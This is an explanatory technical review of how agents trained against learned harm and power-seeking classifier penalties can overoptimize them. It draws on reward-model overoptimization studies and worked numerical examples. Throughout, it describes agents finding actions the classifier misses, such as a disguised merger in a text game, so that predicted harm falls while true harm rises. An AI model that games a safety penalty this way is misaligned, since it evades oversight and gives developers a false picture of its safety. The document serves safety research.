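# Overoptimization of learned power-seeking and harm classifiers used as training penalties

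## Learned penalties and overoptimization

Developers use learned penalties to train AI agents to avoid harmful or power-seeking behavior. They train a second model to recognize the behavior, then subtract its score from the reward the agent learns to maximize. The second model makes mistakes, so an agent trained against it for long enough may learn to lower the score without giving up the behavior. Researchers have studied a similar problem, called overoptimization, in models that predict which answers people prefer.

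In the text game *MetaHuman Inc.*, for example, the player runs a corporation that sells superpowers. According to the publisher's announcement (Fabulich, 2015), players can eliminate or acquire their competitors and can "become the most powerful human being in the world". Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used the game as one of ten test games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with labels for harmful and power-seeking choices.

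Suppose an agent learns to play this game for points, and the highest-scoring path involves taking over a rival company. To discourage this, a designer adds a model that deducts points for choices that look like power-seeking. The deduction for buying the rival is larger than the points it earns. Measured power-seeking then goes down whether the agent settles for a smaller company and a lower score, as the designer hoped, or discovers that offering to "help" the struggling rival leads to the same merger two scenes later without a deduction.

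### The penalty model and its errors

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its actions or words. The task reward is the agent's score for doing the assigned task, before any penalty. In the example, the task reward is game points. Most conversations have no built-in score, so chatbot developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like a response.

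A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. The classifiers in this section score a proposed action or piece of text by how likely it is to be harmful or power-seeking. When that score lowers the agent's reward, the classifier is acting as a penalty model, and the penalty weight sets how much task reward each unit of penalty offsets.

Such a classifier can miss a power-seeking action (a false negative) or flag an innocent one (a false positive). Recall is the share of power-seeking actions that it catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Mujtaba and colleagues trained one classifier for each of the benchmark's four power labels and tested them on games not used in training. The precision figures below are calculated from the recall and F1 scores they report (F1 combines recall and precision into one score).

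| Power label | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 89% | 89% | about 30% |
| Well-being | 87% | 89% | about 16% |
| Social influence | 90% | 87% | about 15% |
| Physical impact | 89% | 85% | about 11% |

A classifier can have high accuracy but low precision because the behavior is rare. For some of the benchmark's harm labels, such as killing, the data had around 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones. A classifier that never flagged anything would be more than 99% accurate on such data. Mujtaba and colleagues chose to favor recall, reasoning that a missed violation is dangerous while a false alarm mostly makes the agent more cautious. This seems reasonable for a safety measure, but on these figures, between seven and nine of every ten flags fall on actions that the annotators did not mark.

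Recall has a further limitation that matters more for training. It is averaged over a fixed set of choices, while an agent in training learns to repeat the choices that earn high reward. If the 13% of socially power-seeking choices that the classifier misses include some high-reward ones, the agent may take those far more often than the test data would suggest.

### Three ways to apply a penalty

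**Reward shaping** changes the reward that the agent learns from. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the task reward for action *a* in situation *s*, *c*(*s*, *a*) the penalty model's score, and *w* the penalty weight. The agent then trains on

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - w \cdot c(s,a)$$

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, tested this form on a chatbot. A reward model scored each response for helpfulness, and a separate cost model scored it for harm. They tried seven penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, a range which suggests that a designer may know little in advance about the right value. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, used a cruder version in 25 text adventures, subtracting a constant 0.5 from the reward whenever their classifier flagged the agent's action as immoral.

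**Policy shaping** leaves the reward alone and intervenes when the agent chooses. Many game-playing agents learn an action value *Q*(*s*, *a*), an estimate of the total future reward that will follow from an action, and favor actions with high values. Policy shaping subtracts a fixed amount from that value when the penalty model's score passes a threshold *τ*:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - w \cdot \mathbf{1}[c(s,a) > \tau]$$

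The last term equals 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set *w* to 10, which was large enough to effectively ban flagged actions. They described the resulting system as an elementary "artificial conscience", and later work kept this name for language-model classifiers in the same role. Their classifier was trained on short descriptions of everyday moral situations, and it read only the action, rewritten as a sentence beginning with "I".

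Under the reward-shaping formula above, the agent gains from any reduction in the score. With a threshold, an action that scores just below the line isn't penalized, so the agent gains nothing by lowering its score further. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting the raw score from the action value, and found that the classifier's noise then hurt the agent's progress in the games.

Policy shaping also has to assess an action before the agent takes it, whereas a shaped reward can be computed after the consequences are visible. In the *MetaHuman* example, a classifier that reads only the offer of help has little information, while one that reads the later scene could detect the merger. However, developers can apply policy shaping to an already trained agent, as Mujtaba and colleagues did by mixing the agent's own choice probabilities with probabilities derived from their classifiers.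 Such an agent never trains against the classifier, but the mixture still favors any harmful action that the classifier wrongly scores as safe.

**A constraint** replaces the fixed penalty weight with a limit on average harm. Dai and colleagues first wrote down a stricter goal, that every response should be harmless, and then relaxed it to a condition on the average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the strict version. Their method subtracts the cost from the reward with a multiplier *λ*, which plays the part of the penalty weight and changes as training goes on:

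$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \, \lambda_k \, (\bar{C}_k - \ell)$$

Here *C̄* is a running average of the cost model's scores, *ℓ* is the limit, *k* counts training steps and *α* sets how fast the multiplier *λ* changes. While the average cost exceeds the limit, *λ* rises and harm is penalized more heavily. Once the average drops below the limit, *λ* falls and training shifts back toward helpfulness. The cost model gives positive scores to harmful responses and negative scores to harmless ones. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the next two. The lower limit required the average response to be harmless by some margin.

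This means the designer doesn't have to guess a weight. However, the average comes from the cost model, so harm that the model misses does not raise it. If the policy shifts to harmful behavior that the cost model doesn't detect, the multiplier will fall just as it would if the policy had become safe.

### Predicted, labeled and real power

So far "power" has meant whatever the classifier detects. It helps to separate three quantities:

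- **Predicted power** is the power-seeking score that the classifier gives.
- **Labeled power** is the score that the annotations give, which the classifier learns to predict.
- **Real power** is the agent's actual ability to bring about outcomes.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals". Money counts as power because it is useful for many goals. An agent's power is measured by how well it could do from its current position, averaged over many randomly drawn goals. If each possible state of the world is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever can expect 1/2, while an agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws. The extra option is therefore worth 1/6 on average across goals. An action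 counts as power-seeking if it leads to states where this average is higher.

The calculation requires the best possible play for every goal, which is impractical in a large text game. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures a related quantity, empowerment, which is the amount of information that an agent's actions carry about the states it later reaches. In one small grid world, the agent's empowerment was very low when fixed boxes confined it to two squares and much higher when it could push the boxes. The paper's estimator works from records of what the agent observed and did, without labels or task rewards. In simple games, its estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the exact values.

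This suggests that researchers can check real power, at least roughly, without relying on annotators. However, empowerment is an imperfect measure. Turner and colleagues describe situations in which it gives counterintuitive results and their own definition does not. Song and colleagues also propose empowerment as a measure of general capability, so a high value may reflect an agent's skill at its task as much as an attempt to gain control.

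A penalty on predicted power can therefore fail to limit real power for two reasons. The classifier may predict the annotations wrongly, which researchers can measure by comparing its predictions with them. The annotations may also misjudge real power, and improving the classifier will not correct that. Even an oracle agent, which researchers steer with the annotations themselves instead of a classifier's predictions, inherits any errors in them.

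The opening of *MetaHuman Inc.* shows how labels might fail to reflect real power. According to Hardcore Gamer's review, the player begins as one of many employees, and the chief executive disappears after naming the player as successor. The player's real power jumps before the player has chosen anything, so a label attached to the player's actions could easily record none of the increase.

### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

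Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to economist Charles Goodhart's remark about monetary policy, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularized. They distinguish three outcomes that the adage covers. In the benign case, the measure stops tracking the goal, but the goal keeps improving. In the weak case, the goal stalls short of its best value. In the strong case, pushing the measure to its extreme drives the goal to its worst value.

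With a power penalty, the benign case would be one where real power kept falling even after the classifier's score had become uninformative. In the weak case, real power would level off while the score kept improving. In the strong case, the penalty would leave the agent with more real power than a milder penalty would have. The adage alone is not enough to predict which case to expect, so the answer has to come from experiments or more specific theory.

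In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized a language model against a learned reward model and tracked two scores. The proxy score comes from the reward model, and the gold score comes from the standard it was trained to imitate. Overoptimization means pushing the proxy score so far that the gold score stops improving or gets worse. In their experiments, the gold score first rose and then fell, regularly enough to fit with simple formulas.

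They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the policy toward higher-scoring outputs. The other was best-of-*n*, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws *n* samples from it and keeps the one that scores highest. To express how far either method had gone, they used the KL divergence, a measure of how different the optimized policy's outputs are from those of the policy it started as. It is zero when the two policies are identical. For best-of-*n* it has a simple formula:

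$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives a KL divergence of about 6 for a thousand samples and about 10 for sixty thousand, so brute-force sampling moves a policy rather slowly. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence than best-of-*n* did for a similar amount of optimization.

KL divergence is also used as a penalty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual training objective for chatbots as the reward model's score minus a multiple of the KL divergence. This term discourages the policy from straying far from its starting point and contains no information about harm. It is included because a learned score is most trustworthy on outputs like those in its training data. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimization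 pushes the policy toward outputs that the data barely covered.

### Two open questions

Like a reward model, a learned penalty uses a score learned from a limited set of labels, and the policy searches for ways to improve that score. But a reward model trains the policy toward whatever scores highest, whereas a penalty only discourages what the classifier flags, and the task reward determines what the policy does instead. If the penalty has a threshold or a limit, the pressure to lower the score can also ease once the score is low enough. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured for reward models may therefore not have the same shape for penalties.

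Penalizing predicted power may reduce it faster than it reduces real power. For example, the classifier for social influence has a recall of 87%. If a penalty eliminated every action that this classifier can catch, and the agent changed nothing else, predicted power would drop to almost nothing and the number of labeled power-seeking actions would fall by 87%. If the agent instead replaced each lost action with a power-seeking one that the classifier misses, predicted power would look just as low, but the labeled count would not fall at all. The result for a real agent would be somewhere between these extremes, depending on how many such substitutes its environment offers and how thoroughly training searches for them. The reward-model experiments are relevant only to this gap between predicted and labeled power. Their gold score was itself the output of a model, so they cannot show whether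 labeled power tracks real power.

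## What is known about overoptimizing reward models

Measuring overoptimization takes a very large number of judgments about how good each response really is, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, called the gold model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). For each pair of responses to a prompt, they recorded the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They collected 100,000 comparisons this way and kept 10% for testing.

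They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the comparisons, and optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against these proxies. The policies were GPT-3 language models that had already learned from human demonstrations to follow instructions. Because the gold model could easily score any response, the researchers could track both the gold and proxy scores during optimization.

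One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When they drew ten samples and kept the one that a small proxy scored highest, the answer was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred samples, the winning answer was about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the winner was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Scores on single prompts are erratic in this way, and the smooth curves described below appear only after averaging over many prompts.

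### Two curves and their peaks

Let the distance *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero. For best-of-*n*, the average gold score *R* then closely followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients *α* and *β* are positive and differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, *α* describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and *β* describes how quickly the benefit wears off.

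To find the peak of each curve, set its slope to zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is *α* − 2*βd*, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is *α* − *β* ln *d* − *β*, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The best-of-*n* curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Beyond these points, the optimized policy is worse than the initial policy. The table gives an example with invented coefficients.

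| | Best-of-*n* (*α* = 1, *β* = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (*α* = 1, *β* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 20 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence where the gain is gone | 25 | 148 |

In this example, the gold score under best-of-*n* peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples. It falls only to 1.16 at 60,000 samples, and losing the whole gain would take around 200 billion. Sampling well past the peak therefore does fairly little harm, but reinforcement learning can move a model just as far from its starting point by training for longer.

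The formulas also differ in how much a better proxy helps. If *β* falls by a quarter, the best-of-*n* peak rises by a third, to 1.67. The reinforcement learning peak rises by more than 70%, to 3.09, and moves from a KL divergence of 20 to 106, because *β* appears in an exponent in the formula for this peak. A small error in estimating *β* would therefore badly misplace the peak.

A formula with two free coefficients can fit many curves, so it is important to test its predictions. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula extrapolated well. For reinforcement learning, they could only fit the formula to the early part of each curve and check it against the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula. They note that the reinforcement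 learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

For best-of-*n*, they calculated the distances from the KL formula in the previous section instead of measuring them. If all the responses that the policy might give are ranked by proxy score, a single sample is equally likely to land at any percentile *u*, from 0 to 1. The best of *n* samples has probability density *n u*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and the KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density. That average is ln *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of ln *u*, which is −1/*n* for the best of *n* samples.

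This derivation assumes that no two responses tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes examples in which the true divergence levels off while the formula keeps growing. Once *n* is so large that the samples nearly always include the top-scoring response, drawing more barely changes the policy. The difference probably matters little for long responses, which rarely repeat, but it could matter for an agent choosing among a handful of actions.

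### What shifts the curves

Larger proxies held up better under optimization. Both best-of-*n* coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and *β* shrank as proxies grew. For reinforcement learning, *α* hardly depended on size, so Gao and colleagues could describe every proxy by its *β* alone. A developer could use such trends from a few small proxies to estimate how far it is safe to optimize against a larger one.

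More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Repeating the same data made almost no difference. On a measure of error where guessing gives 0.693, a proxy that saw 2,000 comparisons once scored 0.686, and one that saw them four times scored 0.684. A proxy that saw 8,000 different comparisons scored 0.655. Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to do clearly better than guessing, although the researchers mention that other experiments inside OpenAI had suggested otherwise.

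Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If this held in general, a more capable policy would not exploit a given proxy any faster. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and later results, described below, are mixed.

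Adding a KL penalty did not improve gold scores either. Policies trained with the penalty reached higher proxy scores at a given KL divergence, but the effect on gold scores was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings, and note that their reinforcement learning algorithm already limits how far the policy can move in each update.

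*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes experiments with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on a reward model. The researchers raised the reward for certain kinds of formatting and trained with three strengths of KL penalty. Formatting increased at the same initial rate at all three strengths. A stronger penalty made the change level off sooner and lower, but only by about half as much as the standard theory predicts. The researchers conjecture that a second, hidden restraint acts alongside the penalty. This fits the idea that a KL penalty mostly determines where training stops and has little influence on which behaviors training rewards along the way.

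### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients with the help of a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional effect, the proxy score equals the gold score plus random noise, and picking high scores partly picks lucky noise. If the gold score *X* and the noise *Z* are independent and normally distributed around zero, a response with proxy score *x̂* has an expected gold score of

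$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true quality does, the expected gold score is half the proxy score. A higher proxy score still means a better response on average, so noise of this kind can't explain why the gold score eventually falls.

Gao and colleagues describe an extremal effect, which occurs when the policy drifts toward responses that the training data barely covered. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy reward model may learn that length is good without limit. The policy will then keep lengthening its answers well past the point where this helps.

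"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" connects regressional and extremal loss to the coefficients *α* and *β*. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to *d*, and *α* is the slope the gold score would have if *β* were zero. The difference between the two slopes can be read as the regressional loss, while *β* mostly reflects the extremal loss. This would explain why *β* shrinks for larger proxies, which presumably generalize better to unusual responses. It is still an interpretation, because the experiment did not vary the noise and the unusual responses separately.

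The classification also includes an adversarial effect, in which the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this because their models were not powerful enough to do it. They warned that their scaling laws may break down once models are powerful enough. Developers now train policies far more capable than the GPT-3 models in that experiment, so this warning deserves more weight than it did in 2022.

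### The same curve without a reward model

Some training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, making each preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether overoptimization still occurs with DPO and two related methods. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the built-in KL restraint, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person.

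With all three methods, the share of wins rose and then fell as the restraint loosened. Loosely restrained models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in *d*, the shape of the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall therefore seems robust, but the exact formula is less certain.

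Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the limited set of comparisons, which leaves most of the policy's behavior undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, where one annotator preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody rated the third. DPO only requires the first two responses to be equally likely. A policy that splits evenly between them meets this condition, but so does one that gives the unrated third response nearly every time. They trained small networks on an artificial version of this problem and found that all three methods moved substantial probability onto responses outside the data.

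In these experiments the 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model was less prone to it. In DPO the same network is both the policy and an implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy. The result is therefore consistent with the benefit that Gao and colleagues found from larger proxies, and it need not conflict with the finding that policy size hardly matters.

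### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let *M* be the number of comparisons and *K* the KL budget, meaning the largest KL divergence that the developer allows. In their model, the best achievable gain in gold score grows in proportion to

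$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The argument treats optimization as a selection problem. Each response in a large pool has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and each is relevant to a given prompt with probability *p*. The policy gets information about the scores only from the comparisons, and the initial policy does not depend on the scores.

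Moving toward rare, excellent responses uses up the KL budget, which limits the gain. A standard inequality from information theory bounds the gain by *K*/*t* + *tσ*²/2 for any positive *t*. Minimizing this over *t* gives a ceiling of *σ*√(2*K*), which explains why the gold score in earlier experiments first rose in proportion to *d*, the square root of the KL divergence.

The data set a second limit. *M* comparisons can mention at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. The policy has no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields only an average score. At best, then, it can pick the highest of about 2*pM* draws from a normal distribution. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly, and the ceiling is

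$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln(1 + 2pM)}$$

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get within a constant factor of these ceilings. The developer picks about √(2*M*) responses and compares every pair once, which reveals their ranking. The policy then draws a random subset of the relevant responses, as large as the KL budget allows, and picks the best. The same approach works with noisy labels if it ranks responses by their share of wins, but the constant is smaller.

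A budget well below ln(*pM*) leaves some of the possible improvement unused, while one well above it allows more optimization than the data can support. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence. With *p* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only around 40%.

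This rule is more useful for scaling up a budget than for choosing the first one, because nobody knows *p*. For 100,000 comparisons, using the ceiling as the budget gives about 12 if every response is relevant to every prompt, and about 5 if one in a thousand is. These budgets correspond to best-of-*n* sampling with roughly 540,000 and 550 samples, respectively.

The theory also predicts a plateau, whereas the earlier experiments found a decline. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues use in their proofs gives every response its expected gold score given the data, so responses the data doesn't cover are rated as average. With such a proxy, further optimization eventually stops raising the gold score but doesn't lower it. A trained neural network, however, may give an unfamiliar response a very high score. The decline thus seems to come from how networks generalize, not just from the shortage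 of data.

An experiment on the effect of training data used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It measured the highest average gold score that best-of-*n* reached with each proxy, using 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, compared with 80.3% for a curve proportional to √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*.

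These results are strong evidence that the returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root. A curve in plain log *M* explained 99.0% of the variation in the same test, and it did slightly better than the square root for the smallest proxy when a third of the labels were wrong. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the square root was significantly better. The two curves are hard to tell apart because plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line over this range of data. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy instead of training one, which keeps the KL divergence below about 8. They needed the gold scores to locate each peak, so a developer who has only the proxy could not find it this way.

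### Other tests since 2025

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical reason why true quality in best-of-*n* rises and then falls as *n* grows. With a larger *n*, the chosen response comes from a higher percentile of the proxy score. If true quality rises with the percentile for most responses but drops near the top, where the proxy's biggest overestimates collect, then drawing more samples first moves the choice away from poor responses and later concentrates it on overrated ones. Khalaf and colleagues conclude that average quality must either move in one direction throughout or turn exactly once. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, which seems too general, since quality that went up and down repeatedly across the percentiles could make the average turn more than once. The conclusion does hold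 for a proxy that fails only near the top.

Overoptimization can occur even when the proxy reward model is wrong about only a few responses. In one test, the proxy was made wrong on only the top 5% of responses. From about 50 samples on, a softer rule that sometimes picked lower-scoring responses did around 10% better than always picking the top-scoring one. In tests with small trained proxies, the gold-standard score, which came from a reward model based on human preferences, also rose and then fell as optimization increased.

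Most of these studies measure quality with another model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead uses school mathematics problems, which have correct answers. Accuracy under best-of-*n* still rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. Accuracy kept improving when the researchers lowered the scores of unfamiliar responses by subtracting an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each response's score. This supports the view that the decline comes largely from responses unlike the training data.

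If so, collecting fresh comparisons on the policy's new responses should help. Gao and colleagues had used their formula to predict by how much. If training covers a distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage and unchanged coefficients, the stages add up to

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

The benefit grows with ln *k*, so each additional stage adds less than the one before. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies and policies. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, and for most variants the gains diminished after three rounds. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than training on only the latest ones. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds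 in every variant. These results roughly match the prediction, but the reward models became more accurate over time, so the assumption of unchanged coefficients does not hold exactly.

A proxy's accuracy on test data can also be a poor guide to what happens when a policy optimizes against it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge which of two stories was better, then used these judges to train story-writing policies. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on test data than judges that answered immediately, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with the immediate judges reached higher peak ratings from the gold model. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. In another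 test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. The accuracy figures for power classifiers in the previous section also come from fixed sets of examples, so they may have the same limitation.

Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. With the reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked after about 130 training steps, a medium-sized one after about 320, and the two smallest after about 460, near the end of training. This may mean that more capable policies find a proxy's weaknesses sooner. The earlier finding on policy size concerned KL divergence, not the number of steps, so these results don't directly contradict it, but they make it harder to assume that a budget suited to a small policy will suit a large one.

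A high gold score can also hide a problem. In one of the best-rated configurations that Raychev and colleagues examined, 94% of the stories began with the same line. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a related case in robot training, where the task success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common. A researcher who only looked for a falling gold score would have missed that failure. This could be a serious gap for a safety penalty, because the rare failure may be the one the penalty is meant to prevent.

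### The conditions behind the formulas

The experiments behind these scaling formulas train a policy only to raise a single learned score, apart from any KL regularization. Training with a classifier penalty also rewards the policy for doing its task.

The policy also maximizes the score without any upper limit, partly because the reward model learns from pairwise comparisons. These show which of two responses is better, but not whether either is good enough, so the score has no natural zero and no level at which the policy could stop.

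Finally, the laws for data measure dataset size in comparisons between pairs of responses. Each comparison provides information about two responses, and a developer can collect as many as the budget allows. The formulas don't directly convert a number of comparisons into a number of labeled examples of a rare behavior, such as the hundred or so killings in the text-game data.

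## How optimization acts on a penalty instead of a reward

A policy trained against a reward model can raise its score directly by finding responses that the model overrates. When a harm classifier used as a penalty misses a harmful action, the agent keeps that action's task reward but gains no bonus, just as it would for a harmless action. Training therefore favors the missed action only if it earns more task reward than the alternatives.

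Suppose a power classifier in *MetaHuman Inc.* fails to flag both a quiet merger that wins points and a threatening speech that wins none. Training will make the merger more common but gives the agent no incentive to make the speech more often, although the classifier is equally wrong about both. The incentive to exploit a penalty model's errors comes from the task reward available where the model errs. The two examples below illustrate some consequences with invented numbers.

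### Illustration: noisy estimates of harm

Suppose an agent chooses among plans. Each plan has a task reward *R*, a true harm *C* and a predicted harm *Ĉ* = *C* + *Z*, where *Z* is noise that is independent of both *R* and *C*. All of these are normally distributed, with an average of zero. The agent draws *n* plans and keeps the one with the highest value of

$$S = R - w\hat{C}$$

where *w* is the penalty weight. With normal variables, selecting for a high *S* shifts every other quantity in proportion to its covariance with *S*. If *m*<sub>*n*</sub> is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, the average changes are

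$$\Delta \hat{C} = m_n\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{C}, S)}{\mathrm{sd}(S)}, \qquad \Delta C = m_n\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(C, S)}{\mathrm{sd}(S)}$$

If harm and task reward are uncorrelated, the two covariances are −*w*(Var(*C*) + Var(*Z*)) and −*w* Var(*C*). Dividing one change by the other gives

$$\frac{\Delta C}{\Delta \hat{C}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{\mathrm{Var}(C) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Gao and colleagues give the same ratio for a reward model with independent noise. The ratio doesn't depend on *w* or *n*, so more optimization keeps reducing true harm, and a developer who knew the amount of noise could correct the reported improvement.

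Now suppose that harm pays. Let *R*, *C* and *Z* each have a variance of 1, let the covariance between task reward and harm be 0.6, and set the penalty weight to 0.4. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{C}, S) = 0.6 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2$$
$$\mathrm{Cov}(C, S) = 0.6 - 0.4 \times 1 = +0.2$$
$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = 1 + 0.4^2 \times 2 - 2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.84$$

For the best of 16 plans, *m*<sub>*n*</sub> is about 1.77. Predicted harm falls by about 0.39, while true harm rises by about the same amount. A developer who saw only the classifier's scores would think the agent was safer than at the start, when it was more harmful.

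Choosing the best of 16 plans without the penalty would have raised true harm by about 1.06, and the penalty prevented almost two thirds of that increase. The penalized agent is therefore more harmful than the starting policy but less harmful than an agent that optimized the task reward without the penalty. The first comparison matters for deciding whether to deploy the agent, and the second for deciding whether to keep the penalty.

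The table shows the average changes at other penalty weights, still for the best of 16 plans.

| Penalty weight | Task reward | Predicted harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.77 | +1.06 | +1.06 |
| 0.4 | +1.46 | −0.39 | +0.39 |
| 0.6 | +1.13 | −1.06 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.53 | −1.84 | −0.53 |
| Very large | −0.75 | −2.50 | −1.25 |

True harm falls below its starting level only if the penalty weight exceeds 0.6, the average extra task reward per unit of true harm. Predicted harm falls once the weight exceeds 0.3, because noise weakens the relationship between predicted harm and task reward. Between 0.3 and 0.6, predicted harm falls while true harm rises. A developer who raised the weight just until predicted harm began to fall would end up in this range.

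Drawing more plans makes every change in the table larger but never reverses its direction. This kind of noise can make a weak penalty look much better than it is, but it can't make true harm first fall and then rise.

### Illustration: a ban on flagged plans

A classifier's errors may also be concentrated in a few blind spots. Suppose 10% of plans are harmful, and every harmful plan earns a higher task reward than any harmless one. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful plans and never flags a harmless one. It therefore flags 9.5% of all plans and misses another 0.5% that are harmful.

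The agent draws *n* plans and keeps the highest-paying one that the classifier did not flag. If the classifier flags all of them, the agent keeps the highest-paying plan anyway. The final plan is harmful if the draw includes at least one missed harmful plan, or if every plan is flagged:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = 1 - 0.995^n + 0.095^n$$

The classifier flags the final plan with probability 0.095<sup>*n*</sup>, which is the predicted harm.

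| Plans drawn | Predicted harm | True harm with the ban | True harm without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 27% |
| 10 | about 0 | 4.9% | 65% |
| 21 | about 0 | 10% | 89% |
| 100 | about 0 | 39% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 99% | almost 100% |

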